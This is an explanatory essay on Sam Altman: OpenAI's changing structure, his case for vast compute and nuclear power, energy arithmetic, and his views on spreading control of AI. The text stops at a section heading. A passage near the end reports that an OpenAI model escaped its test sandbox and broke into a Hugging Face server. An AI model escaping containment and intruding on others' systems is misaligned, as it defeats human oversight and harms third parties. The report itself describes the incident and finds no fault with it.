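# Sam Altman on AI, investment and nuclear power for data centres, and the dispute over his motives

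## Who Sam Altman is, what OpenAI is, and why electricity matters to AI

Sam Altman (born 1985) is an American entrepreneur and investor, and the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. He argues that artificial intelligence will benefit everyone if the world builds enough computing capacity and power stations to run it, and he favours nuclear energy as one source of power. He has also invested a good deal of his own money in nuclear companies, one of which has agreements with OpenAI. Some critics therefore see his argument as a sales pitch, and the dispute over his motives has grown as the amount of money involved has increased.

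### From Y Combinator to OpenAI

Altman left Stanford University in 2005, after two years studying computer science, to start Loopt, a phone service that let friends see each other's location. Loopt was in the first group of companies backed by Y Combinator, an accelerator that gives start-ups a little money and a few months of advice in return for a small share of each. Loopt never attracted many users, and its owners sold it in 2012 for about $43 million. Altman was better at judging other people's companies. He joined Y Combinator as a part-time partner in 2011, and its co-founder Paul Graham chose him to run it in 2014.

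In December 2015 Altman, Elon Musk and a group of engineers and researchers announced OpenAI, a laboratory that would develop AI for the common good. Altman and Musk co-chaired it until Musk left the board in 2018. Altman gave up the presidency of Y Combinator in 2019 to become OpenAI's chief executive. He has held the post since, except for a few days in November 2023 when the board dismissed him and then reinstated him.

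### Three legal forms in ten years

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders. It relied on donations, and its directors had a duty to pursue its purpose. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives that purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

Donations did not keep up with the cost of the research, and a nonprofit cannot sell shares. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary with an unusual cap on investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so someone who invested $10 million could never receive more than $1 billion. Anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board governed the subsidiary.

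By 2025 SoftBank Group, a Japanese investment company, had made part of its investment in OpenAI depend on a change to this arrangement. Its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes a first payment of $10 billion and a second of up to $30 billion. SoftBank would pay the full second sum only if, by the end of 2025 (or, in some circumstances, early in 2026), OpenAI reorganised the way it divides its profits.

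OpenAI completed the reorganisation on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The reorganisation removed the caps on profit, and every shareholder now owns ordinary stock. The Foundation then held 26 percent, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company.

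Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, defended the company's new structure in *Built to benefit everyone*, published the day it took effect. He argued that the company's success now helps the charity, because the Foundation has more to spend when its stake in the company gains value. He also announced a first commitment of $25 billion for health research and technical work on limiting the risks of AI. His argument holds for ordinary success, but the nonprofit would have received more from enormous success under the old rules, which gave it everything above the caps. The Foundation now receives only its proportional share. A warrant (a right to receive more shares later) makes up part of the difference. It gives the Foundation significant extra stock if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would make the company worth about $5 trillion or more.

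The Foundation holds a quarter of the stock in OpenAI Group but controls the company on paper, because it alone has special voting rights that let it appoint every director and replace any of them at any time. Associated Press' *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026) describes the company as "technically under the control of a nonprofit". There is some reason for the word "technically", because most of the people who can overrule the company's board also sit on it. OpenAI lists eight directors of the Foundation, including Altman, and under the arrangements of October 2025 seven of them are also directors of OpenAI Group. The exception is Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. OpenAI promised to move a second director into the same position within a year.

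The ownership shares have shifted since, because issuing new stock shrinks the fraction held by anyone who does not buy enough of it. Microsoft put its interest at about 25 percent in its annual report for the year to June 30, 2026. If the Foundation's holding shrank in the same proportion, it would have stood near 24 percent at that date. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) records an agreement of February 27, 2026 to invest another $30 billion, which on completion would raise SoftBank's total investment to $64.6 billion and its ownership to about 13 percent.

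### The share listing that has not happened yet

OpenAI is still a private company. Its *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC*, dated June 8, 2026, confirmed that the company had sent the US securities regulator a draft of the filing required before a first public sale of shares. OpenAI left the timing open and said some things "are likely easier as a private company". Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told the Associated Press that OpenAI has few other places to look for the capital it needs.

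In September Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, citing safety. He told *Fortune* that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He also said that the company felt no pressure to hurry.

By December, reports also described a shortage of willing investors. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* article, based on six people familiar with the negotiations, that puts the listing in the first half of 2027. In September OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later lowered its target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had received about $11 billion of that by early November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives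 the same targets and listing date, and attributes the cuts to weaker investor interest than expected. None of this proves that Altman's stated reason was false. OpenAI could have been worried about safety while also struggling to raise money, and neither report shows that one delay caused the other. The 2027 date also comes from the press, and OpenAI has changed its timing before.

### Why AI needs so much electricity

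An AI model like those behind ChatGPT is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. To train it, computers process trillions of words of text, repeatedly comparing the model's prediction of the next fragment with the actual one and adjusting the weights slightly to make the next prediction closer. To answer a user's question, computers run it through the finished model's weights, once for nearly every fragment of the answer. Training a model is a huge job that eventually ends, but running it continues for as long as people use it, and the work grows with the number of users and the length of the answers.

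Both jobs consist almost entirely of multiplication and addition, so engineers use chips that can do thousands of these operations at once. A recent AI chip draws about a kilowatt, roughly as much as a microwave oven. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and removing the heat takes more electricity. If each chip needed two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, half a million chips would need one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

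The supply also has to be steady. During training, thousands of chips work in step and constantly exchange results, and a power failure sends the whole run back to its last saved copy. Users send questions at all hours. The chips are so expensive, and go out of date so fast, that their owner loses money whenever they stand idle. Nuclear stations appeal to data centre companies largely because they run day and night in any weather. Gas plants can also provide steady power, as can solar panels with enough batteries. Operators can pause some kinds of work when the grid is short of power, so how steady the supply must be depends partly on how much work and money an interruption would waste.

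Two units recur throughout the dispute, and people often mix them up. A gigawatt (GW) measures power, the rate at which electricity flows at a given moment, and equals one billion watts. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy, the amount that has flowed over a period. Speed and distance are related in the same way. To get from one to the other, multiply by time. A data centre that draws 1 GW for every one of the 8,760 hours in a year uses

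1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 gigawatt-hours = 8.76 TWh,

or about as much as 800,000 American homes. For a power plant the sum needs one correction, since no plant runs at full output all year. An American reactor rated at 1 GW typically manages a little over 90 percent and delivers about 8 TWh. A solar farm with the same rating, at around 25 percent, delivers about 2.2 TWh.

### Nuclear power and the contracts behind it

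Today's nuclear power stations all use fission, which splits heavy atoms, usually uranium, and releases heat that makes steam to turn a turbine. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, such as forms of hydrogen, at temperatures that generally exceed 100 million degrees. No company has yet used it to produce commercial electricity. Small modular reactors are fission reactors of up to about 0.3 GW each. Their designers hope to avoid the long, costly construction of large plants by making most of the parts in factories.

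Oklo, a California company whose board Altman chaired until April 2025, designs small fission reactors. Helion, a Washington State company in which he is a major investor, is trying to build a fusion power plant. Both went through Y Combinator in 2014, the year Altman took charge of it and the year before OpenAI was founded, so his interest in nuclear energy cannot have started as a plan to supply OpenAI. His later advocacy may still be self-interested, since he has had money in the field for most of the time since 2014.

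Young energy companies often sell electricity before they can produce it, using a power purchase agreement, which is a contract to buy electricity from a plant that may not yet exist. The developer can show the contract to lenders as a sign of future income. The buyer usually risks little at first because it pays only for electricity that is delivered, so a signed agreement is weak evidence that the plant will work.

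If the same person has an interest in both the buyer and the seller, the usual safeguard is recusal, which means staying out of the decision. A contract between the two is a related-party deal, which is a transaction between a company and a person or firm closely tied to those who run it. Such deals are common and generally lawful, and accounting rules mainly require companies to disclose them. Those rules also cover some large shareholdings. Microsoft, for example, has to treat OpenAI as a related party, so it reported $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including revenue-sharing payments. Its total investment in OpenAI was $11.9 billion by the end of that year.

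### Timeline, 2015 to December 2026

- December 2015: Altman, Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- 2019: OpenAI creates its capped-profit subsidiary, and Altman becomes chief executive.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- November 2023: The board dismisses Altman and reinstates him within five days.
- January 21, 2025: OpenAI and SoftBank Group announce the Stargate Project, a plan to build data centres and other AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States.
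- October 28, 2025: The business becomes a public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation.
- March 2026: OpenAI closes a funding round with $122 billion in commitments, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Radar Digital.
- May 2026: A judge dismisses Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI after a jury finds that he filed it too late.
- June 8, 2026: OpenAI announces its confidential filing for a share listing.
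- September 2026: Altman says that the listing will not come in 2026.
- December 1, 2026: Press reports put it in the first half of 2027.

Altman's critics and defenders disagree about whether nuclear plants can supply the data centres in time, whether he gains personally from OpenAI's energy deals, whether OpenAI's conduct has matched its stated mission, and who pays for the construction and bears the loss if the expected demand never comes.

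## Altman's case for building far more computing power and electricity

Since 2021 Altman has argued that AI will make almost everything cheaper and almost everyone better off. At first he wrote mainly about the wealth this would create, but since 2024 he has written more about the chips, buildings and power stations it would require, and the quantities he asks for have grown very large.

### From cheap labour to cheap electricity

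Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, which has made computers steadily better and cheaper. In *Moore’s Law for Everything* (2021), Altman predicted that AI would spread this pattern to the rest of the economy, because software that can think and learn would take over more and more of people's work. The journalist Ezra Klein took this to include housing, health care and education, in a summary that appears in Picciano's *Ezra Klein Interviews Sam Altman on the Artificial Intelligence “Revolution”*. Altman warned that most people would end up worse off unless public policy adapted, and he proposed taxes on companies and land. The proceeds could pay every American adult $13,500 a year as early as 2031, according to a CNBC article excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman*.

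At a 2022 seminar, Altman asked listeners to take his technological forecasts seriously but called his economic and policy predictions "probably bad" (GovAI, *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*, 2022). He expected the cost of intelligence to halve every 18 months to two years. He also doubted that simply enlarging language models was the most likely way to reach AGI.

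Altman wrote about cheap energy separately, in two blog posts that do not mention AI. In November 2021, writing about his new investment in Helion, he said that much cheaper energy would greatly improve many people's lives because the cost of energy feeds into the cost of so much else. In July 2022, he repeated the company's goal of electricity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour.

He had linked the two ideas by January 2024, when he spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said AI would consume far more power than people expected, and that "there's no way to get there without a breakthrough". Fortune (2024) quoted him naming fusion and radically cheaper solar power with storage as candidates. Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough* (2024) adds that he wished the world would embrace fission as well.

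That September, in *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) credited AI's progress to deep learning, the method of training large networks of adjustable numbers on data. He argued that deep learning had improved predictably with scale and would improve further with more. He warned that if the world builds too little infrastructure, AI will be a scarce resource that "wars get fought over" and that becomes "mostly a tool for rich ...".

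By 2025 electricity was a major part of Altman's case. In *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), his prepared statement for a US Senate hearing on May 8, he wrote, "Infrastructure is destiny". In his spoken opening, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he predicted a decade of "abundant intelligence and abundant energy". According to Luccioni's *AI Doesn't Need More Energy* (2025), he also told the senators that the cost of AI "will converge to the cost of energy". A month later he gave his reasoning in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025): once robots and automated factories can build data centres, electricity will be the main cost left.

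In the same essay, Altman writes that intelligence "too cheap to meter" is within reach. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made that phrase famous in 1954 by wrongly predicting that Americans' children would have electricity that cheap. Altman had been more careful the year before the essay, when he told an interviewer that the phrase was an aspiration and "not a literal statement", as Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) reported.

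Altman set his most ambitious public target in *Abundant Intelligence*, published on September 23, 2025. He proposed a "factory" that would produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, and he expected it to take years to reach that pace.

OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (July 31, 2026) has a similar title but a more cautious message. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, wrote it, so it is evidence of OpenAI's position and only indirectly of Altman's. She said that AI infrastructure "is not valuable because it is large" and that OpenAI aims to install the right capacity at the right time "against credible demand".

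### The argument in five premises

Altman has never set out the whole argument in one place. Assembled from these texts and remarks, it runs as follows:

1. More compute, the industry's word for computing capacity, makes AI more capable and cheaper to use.
2. Cheap and capable AI brings benefits to nearly everyone.
3. If compute is scarce, someone has to ration AI, and the rich and powerful will get most of it.
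4. Energy is the limit that will bind in the long run.
5. Nuclear power is the best source of steady electricity on the scale required.

If all five are true, the world should build a lot of compute and many reactors. The case for compute rests on the first three, so someone could accept those and still prefer another source of electricity. *The Intelligence Age*, *The Gentle Singularity* and *Abundant Intelligence* all call for more energy or predict an abundance of it, but none of them mentions nuclear power. Altman's preference for nuclear power is evident from his interviews, his blog posts about Helion and his investments.

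### Whether more compute makes AI better and cheaper

Altman stated this premise most exactly in a blog post of February 2025 called *Three Observations*. The intelligence of a model, he wrote, roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it:

intelligence ≈ log(resources).

Under this rule, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. If going from 1 GW to 10 GW buys one step, the next step takes 100 GW and the one after that 1,000 GW. (Better chips and software soften this, since they get more work out of each gigawatt.)

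On its own, the rule looks like a reason to stop building at some point, because each step costs ten times as much as the last. Altman answers that the social and economic value of intelligence grows "super-exponentially", meaning that each equal step in intelligence multiplies the value by a larger factor than the last. Whether more building is worthwhile depends on the size of that factor. If a step multiplies the cost by ten, each dollar buys twice as much value when the factor is twenty and half as much when it is five. From this growth in value, Altman concludes that there is no reason he can see for exponentially growing investment to stop soon, but he offers no measurement of the factor. He has more support for the logarithmic rule, for which he can cite scaling laws, the regularities that researchers have found between a model's resources and its performance.

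His evidence on price is stronger, though he overstates one example. He wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that the price per token (a fragment of text) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI's list prices from the time match that figure only for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. GPT-4o itself cost between a sixth and a quarter as much at launch as GPT-4. Prices have kept falling since. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 percent, to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written.

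Whether more compute makes AI cheaper is less clear. Friar credits a good part of the recent savings to engineering. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol helped rewrite the software that serves customers, which cut serving costs by 20 percent. Engineers also improved how the system around the model kept track of earlier reasoning. With no change to the model itself, Sol's score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. Such gains let OpenAI do more with its existing data centres, but they may not reduce its electricity use, because Altman also expects lower prices to lead to much more use of AI.

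In *Sam Altman Wants 250 Gigawatts of Power. Is That Possible?*, Gardizy (2025) pointed out that GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. In September 2025, that looked like a warning about scale. Models have improved quickly since then, so the premise that scale increases capability has held up well, although scale explains only part of the improvement.

### Whether the benefits would follow

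At the 2022 seminar William Gale, an economist at the Brookings Institution, objected that this kind of progress is hard to achieve in some work. He was describing Baumol's cost disease. A haircut takes about as long as it did 300 years ago, but a barber's pay has to keep up with pay in trades where output per hour has grown, so haircuts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Gale expected health care and education, two of the three goods on Klein's list, to improve more slowly than computing because they depend heavily on human contact. He still said the change would be massive even if productivity doubled every four years in only half of the economy. Altman has since accepted that some prices may rise. In *Three Observations* he expected land and luxury goods to become much more expensive while most other things became cheaper.

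Altman gave his best-known example of the benefits in *Abundant Intelligence*. He wrote that with 10 GW of compute, "maybe" AI could work out how to cure cancer, or it could provide a personal tutor for every student on Earth. If compute were scarce, he argued, the world would have to choose between them.

Altman qualified the claim with "maybe" and made it conditional on AI staying on the path OpenAI expects. He gave no reason why the figure should be 10 GW rather than 1 or 100, and his logarithmic rule describes a smooth curve with no threshold at which a cure appears. The figure matches the 10 GW of data centres that OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had announced the same week, which is a more likely source than any medical estimate.

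Compute is also only one of the things cancer research lacks. Cancer is a large family of diseases, and a treatment that looks good on a computer still has to go through trials in patients, which take years. In June 2020 Altman wrote that almost every COVID-19 group he had offered to help wanted support with clinical trials, and he called starting trials quickly one of the biggest bottlenecks for companies developing drugs and vaccines. AI might still speed up the research a great deal. Altman told the Senate that scientists using it reported being two or three times more productive, though that was their own impression.

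The tutoring half of the example is easier to check. In *The Gentle Singularity* Altman put the energy used by an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. Running for a day, 10 GW supplies 240 gigawatt-hours. Shared among roughly 1.5 billion students, that is

240,000,000,000 watt-hours ÷ 1,500,000,000 students = 160 watt-hours each,

or about 470 average queries per student per day. Even if a good tutor used ten times as much energy per answer, each student would get 47 answers a day. So 10 GW looks like more than enough for written tutoring, and a world with that much compute could probably tutor its students and have plenty left over for cancer research.

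### Scarcity, rationing and revenue

OpenAI says the shortage already exists. Fortune (2025) quoted a company spokesman in November as saying that demand for AI exceeded the available compute. He was probably right, but demand depends on price. OpenAI gives much of its service away, and people will nearly always want more of something free than its maker can supply. Forecasts of demand can also be wrong for a time. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*, noted that the company had reportedly missed its internal target of 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. By July 2026 Friar put the number of active users across OpenAI's models at more than a billion.

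Altman's own figures weaken the fear, raised in *The Intelligence Age*, that AI will become a tool for the rich. If the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold every year, something that costs $1,000 today will cost $10 in two years. Scarcity would then mostly affect the newest and strongest models. That is a narrower problem, but it could still matter a great deal, since a company or an army with the best model might gain an advantage over rivals using last year's.

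The choice between cancer and tutoring has another weakness. Unlike a barrel of oil, a data centre can be reused, working on cancer this year and on something else the next. A shortage of compute therefore causes delay and higher prices more often than it forces people to give up one goal for good.

When compute is short, the company that controls it decides which uses come first. On September 30, 2025, a week after publishing *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman announced Sora 2, a video generator, and an app for sharing its output. He wrote on October 3 that people were making far more videos than OpenAI had expected, many of them for very small audiences, and that the company would "have to somehow make money for video generation". Using compute this way is defensible, since popular products can pay for research, but it shows that much of any new capacity will go to whatever customers want.

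Altman is open about OpenAI's commercial interest in more computing power. In *Abundant Intelligence* he promised new ideas for financing the construction and called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue". That same week, according to Gardizy, he wrote to staff that OpenAI was in "a compute competition against better-resourced companies" and had to keep its lead. Friar describes a cycle in which better AI attracts more users, whose payments support more investment, which improves the AI again. On this view the public benefit and the revenue come from the same source, which gives Altman a reason to overestimate the benefit. Axios made that point about *The Intelligence Age*, which appeared while OpenAI was reportedly closing an investment round that valued it at about $150 billion.

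### Whether energy is the limit

Energy could hold AI back by costing too much or by not being available, and Altman's prediction that the cost of AI will approach the cost of energy is about price. At today's prices electricity is a small part of the bill. Gardizy puts the cost of a 1 GW data centre at around $50 billion. Most of that goes on chips, so suppose the owner spreads it over five years, at $10 billion a year. Electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a fairly typical price for a large American user, would add

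8,760,000,000 kilowatt-hours × $0.06 = about $526 million a year,

or 5 percent of the total. If Helion reached its goal of 1 cent, the electricity bill would fall to about $88 million, and the total cost of running the data centre would fall by only 4 percent. For electricity to make up even half of the cost, the price of everything else would have to drop by about 95 percent. Altman does predict something like this, but only after machines have taken over the building of data centres.

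The availability of electricity is a much better argument. A $50 billion data centre earns nothing while it waits for a grid connection, and its owner would pay several times the normal price to get electricity a year sooner, so some companies have started to build their own power plants. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, lists slow grid connections among the main limits on growth in its latest *World Energy Outlook*. Projects planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, according to Asianet Newsable's November 2026 report on the outlook.

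The IEA names other shortages, including memory, power equipment and the packaging that joins chips together. Gardizy adds the machines from the Dutch company ASML that make advanced chips, and factory space at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. At the Senate hearing where Altman spoke, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, suggested in a submitted statement that the biggest obstacle might be a lack of skilled workers. He estimated that the United States would need to recruit and train half a million new electricians over the next decade. Electricity is therefore one of several limits, and which one is reached first depends on the place and the year.

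Sasha Luccioni, who researches the environmental effects of AI, argues that AI does not need more energy and that power over it needs to be less concentrated in a few companies. She objects to the industry's preference for ever bigger models, which Altman takes for granted in his forecast.

### Whether the answer is nuclear

Fortune (2025) reported in September that Altman openly prefers nuclear power to other energy sources because reactors provide steady, concentrated output. But other sources can also be steady, and at Davos Altman himself treated cheap solar power with storage as an alternative to fusion.

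In September 2025 OpenAI's largest site, at Abilene in Texas, drew power from the grid and gas turbines. The company planned to power further Texas sites with gas, wind and solar, and Gardizy's source expected gas to supply the most. Timing partly explains why these plans didn't include nuclear power. Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told Fortune that as far as he knew, less than a gigawatt of new nuclear power could reach the grid before 2030.

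Scale is another difficulty. The world's reactors have a combined capacity of a little under 400 GW. To supply 250 GW, the largest figure linked to Altman, the industry would have to build roughly two-thirds of that capacity again for a single company.

### The arithmetic of a gigawatt a week

A factory that produced a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week would produce 52 GW in a year. If all of it then ran constantly, it would use

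52 GW × 8.76 TWh per GW = about 455 TWh a year.

The world's data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, according to IEA figures that Enlit World reported in April 2026. One year's production from Altman's factory would therefore need almost that much electricity, and each further year's production would add the same amount again.

The IEA expects data centres worldwide to use 1,000 TWh in 2030 if governments keep to their stated policies, 515 TWh more than five years earlier. AI would account for about three-quarters of the increase. At full speed, the factory would add demand equal to 88 percent of the entire five-year increase every year.

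Gardizy reported that Altman had suggested a still larger total inside OpenAI, 250 GW by 2033. The table compares it with the other quantities, assuming constant operation.

| | Power | Electricity in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's cancer or tutoring example | 10 GW | 88 TWh |
| OpenAI's commitments in November 2025 | 30 GW | 263 TWh |
| One year at a gigawatt a week | 52 GW | 455 TWh |
| All data centres in 2025 | 55 GW on average | 485 TWh |
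| All data centres in 2030, IEA projection | 114 GW on average | 1,000 TWh |
| OpenAI in 2033, reported internal aim | 250 GW | 2,190 TWh |

At full power, OpenAI's internal target of 250 GW by 2033 would use more than twice as much electricity as the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030, and about half of what the United States now uses in total. The comparison is a little unfair, because the dates are three years apart and data centres rarely draw their full rated power. If global data-centre use kept growing after 2030 at the rate the IEA projects up to then, about 16 percent a year, it would reach roughly 1,540 TWh in 2033. At an average of 70 percent of rated power, 250 GW would use about 1,530 TWh, so OpenAI alone would need about as much electricity as this projection gives for all the world's data centres.

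OpenAI expected to finish 2025 with about 2.4 GW of capacity running on Nvidia chips, up from 0.23 GW at the start of 2024. To reach 250 GW eight years later, its capacity would have to grow by about 79 percent a year, which is slower than in 2024 and 2025, when it more than tripled each year. But at that rate OpenAI would have to add about 110 GW in the last year alone, or more than 2 GW a week. OpenAI never announced 250 GW as a target, and Gardizy calls the figure aspirational and puts the cost at $12.5 trillion at 2025 prices.

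### Which targets have changed

Fortune (2025) reported in November that OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to the equivalent of 30 GW, which the company described as running over eight years. By April 2026 it planned to spend as much as $600 billion on compute by 2030. Futurism's *Bragging Rights* called this less than half of the original promise, but the two totals cover different periods. Spread evenly, the first comes to $175 billion a year over eight years and the second to $120 billion a year over the five years from 2026 to 2030, a drop of about a third. The real cut could be smaller, because OpenAI may always have meant to spend more in the later years.

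OpenAI announced in 2026 that it had already secured 10 GW of capacity in the United States, a target it had set for 2029, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. The total includes capacity under contract, 3 GW of it signed in the previous 90 days, so it is a poor guide to how many data centres are running. OpenAI had meanwhile dropped a site in Norway and paused a British project because of high energy costs. The British case suggests that the price of electricity can matter after all. At four times the 6 cents assumed above, electricity would make up about a sixth of a data centre's yearly cost.

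On October 29, 2025, Altman repeated the goal of adding a gigawatt of compute a week and said OpenAI wanted to do it at a "greatly reduced cost", as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week* reported. He set no date for reaching it. Friar's July 2026 essay gives no target in gigawatts and says that technical and commercial milestones help determine when each project goes ahead.

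## Altman's case that control of AI should be widely shared

Altman expects AI to become far more capable than people, and a few companies, including his own, would run most of the data centres he wants to build. He has said since at least 2017 that OpenAI should answer to everyone. His ideas about how to achieve that have changed, from a board that could dismiss him to an agreement among AI companies to limit how capable their models become.

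### From OpenAI's board to a contest between countries

In 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit with no business attached, Altman said it never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders and wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole". The remark appears in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argues for keeping the nonprofit in charge.

By 2023 the nonprofit governed a fast-growing company. At a Bloomberg technology conference in San Francisco that June, Altman said that people should not trust him, because AI was too important to leave to any one person, and that it mattered that the nonprofit's board could fire him. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*, he also said that control of large AI models must pass to all people in the near future. The board fired him five months later but took him back within days. Even a stronger board would have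 left oversight to a handful of directors and given the public no role.

He had described a larger role for the public a month before the conference, in a post he wrote with his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wanted the public to decide democratically what limits and goals superintelligent AI should have. Within those limits, each user would have "a lot of control", The Decoder reported.

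In July 2024 Altman wrote about control mainly as a contest between countries. He argued that "democratic AI" was ahead of "authoritarian AI" because the American political system had empowered companies and researchers to build, and he called for many more data centres and power plants to keep the lead, according to Fortune (2024). "Democratic" here describes the country where a company works, not how the company makes decisions, so a firm with one all-powerful owner could build democratic AI in this sense.

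### The post after the firebombing

At about 3:45 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It bounced off, and nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man that day. He allegedly then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside, according to a criminal complaint described in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026) cites a *San Francisco Chronicle* report that the suspect had recently written of his fear that AI would "lead to human extinction".

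Altman responded that afternoon with a personal blog post. He linked the attack to a critical *New Yorker* profile of him, which he called "incendiary", a word he later took back. He also wrote that the public's fear of AI was justified.

The post compares the struggle among AI companies to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts nearly everyone who wants it. PC Gamer quotes Altman's explanation that the ring is "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", rather than AGI itself. His solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* reports that he proposed to do this through "individual empowerment" and by making sure that the democratic system stays in control. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to be a voice and a stakeholder, "but not to have all the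 power".

In Tolkien's story, the heroes destroy the ring because even good people cannot use it safely. Altman instead wants to share AGI widely, which is more convenient for a company that wants to keep building it. Sharing still makes some sense, since a person has less to gain from controlling AGI if everyone else has it too. But this works only if the AGI everyone else has is about as good as the AGI its makers keep for themselves.

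Altman also admitted mistakes. He wrote that being "conflict-averse" had caused great pain for him and for OpenAI, and that he had mishandled his conflict with the former board. He had also underestimated "the power of words and narratives". He said OpenAI was now a major platform and needed to behave more predictably. These are mostly faults of management, and in listing them he did not concede that OpenAI had gathered too much power. He was proud of his record on that subject, because he had resisted Elon Musk's attempt to control OpenAI alone.

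Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a rival AI company, agreed with Altman that the democratic process should be more powerful than companies. He was less persuaded by Altman's request for calmer language, because Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He also accused OpenAI of fighting laws that would give the public a say.

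Altman added some detail over the next three months. In *Our principles*, dated April 26, Altman (2026) warned against a small group holding power in the future. The principles go further than the blog post by holding that access to AI is not enough and that more people must also take part in governing it, as Tech2 reported. *Our principles* also allows that OpenAI might at times have to trade some empowerment for more resilience.

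In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that the world would be safer with power widely distributed. They also called for an international body that could slow the most advanced AI development if necessary, according to The Decoder. In July, Altman told readers of the *Financial Times* that AI companies develop the technology but "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

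### Liberty, safety and fear

In an interview with the podcaster David Senra on August 23, 2026, Altman said he worried that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI and that everyone else would lose their say. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said. He also worried that AI itself might escape human control, but he thought that fear of this could help concentrate power. Some people are so frightened by the risks, he said, that they want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety".

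Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, wrote that this almost certainly referred to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Altman's worry is reasonable. If a government allowed only a few trusted laboratories to build powerful AI, those laboratories would gain a protected position, and the public would have to rely on their good behaviour. But some safety rules take power away from companies. Wheatley describes Amodei as one of the industry's biggest advocates of government regulation. If a law let officials block a dangerous model, elected representatives would clearly be making the rules, which is what Altman had asked for in July.

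An accident that summer had made losing control of AI seem a less remote danger. During a test, an OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and broke into a server belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman described the accident on September 15 at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, and called it the worst OpenAI had seen.

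Altman gave equal weight there to the danger from companies like his own. He said some of them "could get too much power" and use it to influence the economy or push a worldview on people, and that "the world is right to be afraid of this". In *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*, Constantin (2026) reported that Altman described a "narrow path" between a loss of control and too much concentration of power. Altman added that no company should make its safety depend on what its rivals do.

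In an interview published the same day, Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must set OpenAI's pace. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) summarises his rule that OpenAI should not train or release a model unless it can make a credible safety case, an evidence-backed argument that people can control and monitor the model and that it does what they intend. The rule is demanding if OpenAI applies it strictly, but OpenAI would judge its own safety case, so the rule gives no one else a share in the decision.

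### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

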